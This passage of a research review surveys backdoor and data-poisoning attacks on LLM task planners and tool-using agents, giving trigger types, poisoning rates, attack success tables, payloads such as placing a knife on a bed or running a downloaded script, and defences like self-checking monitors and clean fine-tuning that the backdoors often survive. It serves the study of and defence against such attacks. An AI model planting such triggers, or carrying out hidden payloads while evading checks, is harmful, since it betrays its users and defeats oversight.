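| Scene | PaLM2 | 100% | 36% | 80.6% | 70% |
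| Retrieved note | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 35.5% | 100% | 66% |
| Retrieved note | LLaMA2-7B | 96.8% | 35.5% | 98.4% | 80% |
| Retrieved note | PaLM2 | 95.2% | 35.5% | 98.4% | 72% |

Word triggers were as reliable in these planners as in ordinary classifiers. A poisoning rate of 7.5% was enough to bring the attack success rate near 100% on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2. Jiao and colleagues also checked that the trigger words had little effect on cleanly fine-tuned models, whose accuracy changed by at most 8 points when the words were added.

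Scenes worked less well as triggers. Jiao and colleagues report a success rate of over 65% for this attack in their summary, but PaLM2 reached only 36% on the street scenes. On the highway task, the scene backdoor also cut GPT-3.5's clean accuracy from 100% to 78%, a loss that an owner would probably notice. The models mistook similar scenes for the trigger in 2% to 42% of cases. In a simpler version of the attack, GPT-3.5 did so in 96% of cases, so it had learned to react to almost any scene of the same general kind.

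The attack through retrieved notes succeeded 35.5% of the time on all three models because the search found the poisoned note in 11 of 31 cases, and the backdoor worked whenever the note was found. The search succeeded far more often on the highway task, where the note described a rare and very specific situation.

The tests were small. The street-scene test for clean accuracy had 50 descriptions, so each answer changes the result by two percentage points. GPT-4 wrote the decisions that were counted as correct, and these matched the majority view of three human judges in about nine of the ten scenes they judged.

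### A harmful errand added to a household task

BALD also includes a test in which the model writes a whole plan. Jiao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write short programs for a robot in VirtualHome, and the payload was to put a knife on the bed. They counted an attack as successful if the knife was on the bed at the end, whatever else happened. This is a better measure than counting matching steps, because an incomplete plan scores nothing.

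The attack success rate was 100% for the word and retrieved-note attacks, and 85% for the scene attack. The model with the word backdoor completed 47% of ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for a cleanly fine-tuned model. However, the set used for ordinary tasks and for the word attack had only ten tasks, and a perfect score on so few is compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

Unlike MuTRAP, these results let us compare labels and plans produced by the same model. With word triggers, GPT-3.5 had an attack success rate of 100% whether it chose between two lanes, picked one of five actions or wrote a program. So moving from labels to plans didn't weaken the backdoor, at least when the payload was the same task every time.

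In the published examples, the attacker's fixed steps either replace the user's task or are added to it. With a word trigger, the model dropped the user's request and wrote only the steps with the knife. With a scene trigger, it first wrote a complete program to put a plate in the sink, and then added the steps with the knife. Like the plan that makes coffee and also unlocks the front door, this second program would pass a test that checks only the user's task.

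### How well did defences work against BALD?

Jiao and colleagues tested several defences on the driving tasks. The table gives the ASR and clean accuracy before and after each one:

| Defence | Trigger and task | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the ten most unusual words from the input | Word, street scenes | 100% to 24% | 74% to 64% |
| Remove the ten most unusual words from the input | Scene, street scenes | 78% to 76% | 64% to 60% |
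| Add random words to the data during the poisoned fine-tuning | Word, two lanes | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Fine-tune again on a small clean set | Word, two lanes | 100% to 58% | 100% to 100% |
| Fine-tune on triggered examples with correct answers | Word, two lanes | 100% to 0% | 100% to 100% |

Removing unusual words did not help against scene triggers, which contain no unusual words, and it made each decision take about eight times as long. Only the last defence removed the backdoor completely, but it requires the defender to know the trigger.

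The fall to 58% measures persistence, but only for a choice between two lanes. Neither MuTRAP nor BALD tests whether a backdoor that produces a multi-step plan survives clean training.

Jiao and colleagues tried to defend against the attack that uses retrieved notes by adding correct examples to the prompt. Two examples were enough to make PaLM2 mostly behave normally, but GPT-3.5 still carried out the backdoor behavior almost every time with ten.

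### Does a harmful plan reach the motors?

A robot often needs another step to turn a plan into movement, and a backdoor's effect can be lost in that step. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to drive a small robot car. The payload was to turn left whatever the user had asked for.

They built two versions of the backdoor. In the first, the model learned to write the wrong instruction in plain English, and the system then prompted the same model again to turn that instruction into a numerical command. The trigger changed the English text, but the final command usually still followed the user's original request. In the second, the model learned to write the wrong numerical command directly. This worked for 83% of triggered requests on average, while more than 93% of ordinary requests led to the right movement.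 Each version's training data had about 500 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones, a far higher poisoning rate than in the MuTRAP experiments.

The result suggests that harmful text may not lead to a harmful action, depending on the system's design. MuTRAP's payload already consists of the robot's own basic actions, so a later step is less able to correct it. The payload in the car is also a single choice from four movements, and Xie and Wei-Kocsis report no exact rate for the version that failed.

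They also added a second model that compares each command with the user's request and blocks the command if the two conflict. This lowered the ASR to about 20%, but increased the delay between the request and the movement from under one second to eight or nine seconds. Such a check suits payloads that contradict the request. It would be less able to detect an attack in which the planner did what the user asked but chose the attacker's brand of coffee.

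### Attacks that leave the planner unchanged

Some attacks called backdoors don't involve training the planner. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) poison a few of the worked examples in the prompt of a model that writes programs for robots. When a request contains a certain word, the model writes a program with a hidden defect that takes effect only when the robot's camera sees a certain object. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists this attack alongside MuTRAP and BALD as a backdoor in a task planner. But the attack doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting the poisoned examples ends it, so it tests how well a model follows bad examples, not whether someone can train a backdoor into it.

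The two kinds of attack also seem to succeed under different conditions. Jiao and colleagues applied BadChain, which like Liu's attack works through poisoned examples in the prompt, to models they had fine-tuned for driving. It succeeded only 6% to 48% of the time, while their own word triggers reached 100% on the same tasks. Liu's attack might do better than BadChain, since its examples are more elaborate, but results from one kind of attack are a poor guide to the other.

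TrojanRobot puts the backdoor outside the planner. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker inserts a malicious vision-language model between the planner and the robot's object-recognition component. When a certain object comes into view, this model rewrites the instructions. The planner can be clean, so the attack shows what a malicious component can do to a robot, but not how planners learn triggers.

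*Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) used the largest open models in any of these experiments, three with 27, 70 and 72 billion parameters, to steer simulated four-legged robots out of a room. The trigger was a sequence of the robot's own recent movements, and the payload was to stop. The attack worked in 10 out of 10 trials in every setting but one, where a robot left the room before the researchers could insert the trigger. However, the rule linking trigger to payload was written in plain words in the standing instructions, so the models only had to obey it. The experiment shows that models of this size can watch for a condition in a list of past actions and respond to it, which a planted backdoor would also require. It does not show how many poisoned examples would be needed to teach them the rule.

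## Have backdoors been planted in agents that use tools?

Researchers have planted backdoors in agents that shop online, manage databases and write computer commands. An agent is a planning model that works in a loop. It writes a thought about what to do next, takes an action such as a search or a command, receives an observation (the result of that action), and starts again. The robot planners mostly wrote a whole plan in one go.

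Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, describe each step roughly like this:

$$
(t_i,a_i)\sim\pi_\theta\big(\cdot\mid q,\;t_{<i},\,a_{<i},\,o_{<i}\big),\qquad o_i=O(t_i,a_i)
$$

Here q is the user's request, and t_i, a_i and o_i are the thought, action and observation at step i. π_θ gives the model's probabilities for the next thought and action, and O is the environment, such as a website or a file system. Everything after the vertical bar is input, so a trigger can appear in the request or in any earlier observation. The payload can be any thought or action, even if the final answer is correct.

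An attacker can plant such a backdoor by adding poisoned traces to the fine-tuning data. A trace is a record of a whole task, including all the agent's thoughts and actions. *Kerkoporta* (2026), which studies coding agents, explains that fine-tuning normally computes the loss only on the model's own turns. Tool results serve only as context, so the model learns to react to a result but not to write one. In the paper's example, a user makes a harmless request to search some code, and the search result contains the trigger.

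### Triggers in the request and in the search results

Yang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat as a shopping agent and tried both positions for the trigger. In one version, a request for a certain type of shoe made the agent search for one brand and buy only that. In the other, the agent searched as usual but chose that brand whenever it appeared in the results. The clean training set had 1,866 traces, 351 of them about shopping, and each attack had 100 test requests:

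| Poisoned traces | ASR, trigger in the request | ASR, trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

Fifty traces are 2.6% of the whole training set. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) also finds that a small number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor in an agent, as in other models. It adds a way to deliver them, which is to poison the environment where a developer's agent is collecting its training traces.

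Yang and colleagues conclude that a trigger is harder to learn when it comes from an observation. The table supports this for their two attacks, but the attacks also had different payloads. One agent only had to add a brand to its first search, while the other had to pick that brand from a list of alternatives. When the researchers widened both attacks to more kinds of clothing, the gap at 50 traces shrank to 7 percentage points (68% against 61%).

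The backdoored agents completed about as many purchases as the clean ones, but their purchases matched the requests less well, so a tester who counted only completed purchases would have missed the difference. With 50 poisoned traces, the average match score fell to 48 when the trigger was in the request and to 40 when it was in the search results, compared with 55 to 65 for clean agents.

Ordinary customers set off both of these triggers without knowing it. An attacker can also place a trigger where an agent will come across it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes BadAgent, an early attack that puts the trigger either in the user's input or in the environment, for example in an invisible part of a web page.

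### A payload that leaves the answer correct

In a third experiment, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to use online tools and tried to make it prefer one of three translation tools. The user still gets a correct translation, but an attacker who runs the preferred tool needs only one call to read the user's text.

The training set had about 4,000 traces, of which 80 were translations. Yang and colleagues varied how many of those 80 used the attacker's tool, from none to all. The agent became more likely to call that tool, and it completed about as many tasks as before.

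This is a slanted plan like those discussed for small generators, where the attacker chooses among plans that the user would accept. It is also easy to learn, because when every translation in the training data uses the same tool, no clean example shows a different choice. An agent trained on honest data would pick up the same preference if one tool happened to be common. The experiment shows that poisoned traces can control which tool an agent uses, but it doesn't test whether the agent can learn to switch tools only when a separate signal is present.

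### Can poisoned web text plant a command in an agent?

All of these attacks need access to the fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues instead gave the attacker access only to the pretraining text. They trained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the text.

They then turned each model into an agent that writes shell commands, using only clean data. The models went through supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks with answers that a program could check. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time without changing the command.

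Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. One was a kind of file path that includes a certain company's name, which can occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string that the attacker has to inject, for instance in a log excerpt attached to the request. For each trigger, they compared poisoned documents that showed sample conversations with poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. The statements worked far better. With the natural trigger and the largest model, the success rate over 32 tries was 92.7% for statements and 3.2% for conversations.

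The results below are for the statements, after all the clean training, and are averages over three training runs:

| Trigger | Parameters | ASR, single try | Success in at least one of 32 tries | Range over the three runs (32 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% |
| Natural | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% |
| Natural | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% |
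| Injected | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| Injected | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% |
| Injected | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% |

Hu and colleagues lead with the rates for 32 tries, which are not comparable with the attack success rates (ASRs) in most other work. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

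$$
1-(1-p)^{32}
$$

A backdoor that works on 8% of independent tries would work at least once in 32 tries about 93% of the time (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93). With the natural trigger, the largest model's single-try rate was much higher, at 50.9%, so this backdoor is strong by either measure. With the injected trigger, however, even the largest model ran the command on fewer than 1 in 50 single tries.

Each request was tried 32 times, and those tries were not independent. With the injected trigger, one of the 4-billion-parameter models had a single-try success rate of 4.0%. If the tries had been independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 would have been 73%, but the attack succeeded at least once on only 20.0% of requests. Some requests must have set off the backdoor repeatedly, while most never did. An attacker whose trigger reached 32 different requests, drawn at random from the same set,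 would have a 73% chance of at least one success, so repeating one request understates the risk from a widely used agent.

The clean training did not remove the backdoor. With the natural trigger and the largest model, the rate over 32 tries was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues say the rate rose because the model has to learn the conversation format before it can respond to a request with the command. The reinforcement learning covered only 200 tasks, so longer training might have had more effect.

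### Is the natural trigger really so much stronger?

Clean models never wrote the command, with or without a trigger. The poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of answers when the injected trigger was absent or replaced with a neutral identifier. This false trigger rate is very low, but the test used only requests written for the injected trigger.

The natural trigger worked equally well with paths from the poisoned documents and with new ones, so the backdoor doesn't depend on a memorised path. But the trigger appeared in requests to set up software or machines, and the models may have learned to respond partly to the setup request itself. Hu and colleagues did not report what happens when such a request contains a path with another company's name.

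The kind of request could also explain part of the gap between the two triggers. Downloading and running a script is a plausible way to set up a machine but not to list files, and Hu and colleagues deliberately removed requests to download or install anything from the test of the injected trigger. So only the natural trigger came with requests that suited the payload. Putting the injected trigger into the setup requests could separate the two effects.

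### Does greater ability explain the rise with size?

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Alternatively, the smaller models may have been worse agents that often failed to write any usable command.

Differences in ability can't fully explain the success rates. The 4-billion-parameter models trained on sample conversations succeeded at a small fraction of the rate of those trained on statements, though both groups had the same size and the same clean training. The three 1.7-billion-parameter models with the natural trigger differed only in their random seed, yet their success rates over 32 tries ranged from 24% to 84%.

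The test also required little agentic skill. Hu and colleagues looked for the payload in a single answer of up to 256 tokens, without running any commands or returning any results to the model. The payload was essentially the same line of text each time. In a sample of these answers, a language model rated 98.5% of the commands for the natural trigger as functional, and 93.7% of those for the injected one.

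Even so, the smaller models may have been less able to produce a correctly formatted command when a request was unfamiliar. One could check this by pretraining the same models on documents that link a different signal to a harmless command, then comparing how often each size produces that command when given the signal. If the smallest model rarely did so, its low attack success rate would be weak evidence that it resists backdoors.

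The rise with size also disappears in some of the additional experiments. Hu and colleagues trained one model of each size with 50,000 poisoned documents and the injected trigger, giving the larger models more clean text. The success rates over 32 tries were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. The poisoned share fell with model size, from 0.07% to 0.01%, which may have weakened the backdoor in the largest model. But with only one run per size, chance is an equally good explanation.

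With 250 poisoned documents, no model wrote the command after the clean training. This is consistent with the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found was enough to produce gibberish, because the new documents were only about 200 tokens long, and it takes about 2,500 of them to match the amount of text in Souly's 250. With that many, the largest model wrote the command at least once in 32 tries for 14 of 1,000 requests, and its single-try rate was 0.07%. Getting a model to write a working command even after clean training evidently takes much more poisoned text than getting it to write gibberish.

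Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they planted only a fixed command. They leave open whether an attacker could use pretraining data to plant a payload that the agent adapts to the computer it is working on, such as a security flaw written to fit a particular program.

### Backdoors and poisoned inputs

An agent keeps adding to its own input, which gives a trigger more than one chance to act. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, describe this as

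$$
x_{t+1}=x_t\cup\{p_t,\,m_t,\,o_t\}
$$

where x_t is what the model can see at step t, p_t is its plan, m_t is what it retrieves from memory, and o_t is the result from a tool. A poisoned note that enters at one step is still there at the next, where it can change the plan and therefore the next action.

One study tested seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or drive a simulated car. In agents built on GPT models, the average success rate was 43.58% for attacks on the plan, 77.97% for attacks on memory and 60.28% for attacks on tools. The study reports these figures as how often triggers persisted, but they measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, not how many steps the trigger lasted.

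For the GPT models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, Feng and colleagues wrapped one part of the agent in code that supplied a poisoned plan, a poisoned note or a false tool result. They did not train the models on poisoned data, so the models had no backdoor in the sense used here. The experiments are therefore closer to prompt injection. They show what happens once bad material is in the input, but not how easily training would teach these models to respond to a trigger.

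The same caution applies to the "training-free" backdoor in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The attacker writes the rule that links trigger and payload into the agent's standing instructions, as in the experiment with four-legged robots.

The averages in *BackdoorAgent* also combine very different results. The tool figure averages two attacks, which succeeded 88% and 33% of the time, while the planning figure comes from a single attack. None of the three figures includes the website tasks, on which every attack against GPT-4o-mini succeeded less than 9% of the time. Feng and colleagues don't report how often an agent shows the attacker's behaviour without an attack. The two GPT models completed only 40% and 58% of the driving tasks under normal conditions, so some of the apparent attack successes on those tasks may have been ordinary mistakes.

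### Can an agent check itself?

Defences designed for classifiers have done badly on agents. Yang and colleagues tried one that looks for unusual internal vectors, and set it to flag 5% of clean cases. It missed at least 95% of the backdoored cases when it had to check every thought. When they specified which thought to check, it missed between 83% and 100%. They suggest that the payload is hard to detect because it is often just a short phrase within a long thought.

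*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReAgent, a defence that uses the agent's thoughts to detect attacks. At each step, the agent's own language model checks whether the action fits the preceding thought. When the task is finished, the model reconstructs the user's request from the thoughts alone and compares it with the real request.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the word "error" in a file, and a backdoor makes the agent delete the file. If the thought is "I need to search the file", the first comparison should reveal that the action doesn't match. An attacker could avoid this mismatch by changing the thought to "I need to delete this file", but then the reconstructed request will include a deletion that the user never asked for, which makes the backdoor easier to detect with the second comparison.

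Li and colleagues tested this on agents whose training data was 50% poisoned. The table shows how often the payload still went undetected:

| Task | Where the payload appears | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing files | Thoughts and actions | 24% | 30% | 28% | 4% to 5% |
| Managing files | Actions only | 44% | 47% | 24% | 3% to 6% |
| Database | Thoughts and actions | 4% | 6% | 10% | 6% to 8% |
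| Database | Actions only | 2% | 14% | 33% | 5% to 10% |
| Shopping | Thoughts and actions | 12% | 16% | 37% | 16% to 24% |
| Shopping | Actions only | 10% | 21% | 48% | 12% to 22% |

The main comparison doesn't include agents without any defence. In the database and shopping tasks, however, attacks still succeeded 84% to 99% of the time against a simple defence that rewords the request, so ReAgent clearly caught most of these attacks. In file management, the attack success rate with rewording alone was as low as 46%, so ReAgent's benefit is less certain.

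The comparison of requests happens after the agent has finished, which can be too late to prevent harm. In the database task, the payload deletes rows from a table, and an alarm at the end can't restore them. The step-by-step comparison could stop a harmful command if it ran before the command did. To stop payloads that also appear in its thoughts, the agent would have to reconstruct the request before each risky action, from an incomplete set of thoughts.

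The shopping task had the most false alarms, and Li and colleagues say that their method struggles when the payload fits the request. A user who asks for shoes and gets the attacker's brand has still received what they asked for. The preference for a translation tool would probably be even harder to detect, since the thoughts, the action and the reconstructed request would all be about translating the text. Detecting this kind of slant would require the comparison suggested for planners, which involves counting the agent's choices over many requests.

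Li and colleagues also rely on the backdoored model to judge its own actions correctly. They report no test in which the attacker trained the agent to approve its own harmful actions. A separate model could check the actions instead, as in the robot car, but this would take extra time.

### Does clean training remove an agent's backdoor?

Li and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from a Llama-3-8B database agent by fine-tuning it on clean data. After three passes through 3,000 examples, the attack still succeeded 93% of the time. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* likewise reports that the BadAgent attack's success rate hardly fell after fine-tuning on clean data.

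The test by Li and colleagues was easy for the backdoor to survive because the clean examples were general chatbot conversations, not database tasks. The agent's original training had included 2,000 conversations from the same collection, so training on more of them was unlikely to change how it handled databases. Clean traces of database updates would have made the test harder, because the trigger, a common word in such requests, would have appeared with the correct actions.

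*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined how later fine-tuning affected a wider range of agent backdoors. It erased some, weakened others, left some intact and redirected the rest. In some agents, the harmful action disappeared but the model still recognised the trigger, so a test that counted only harmful actions would have missed the backdoor.
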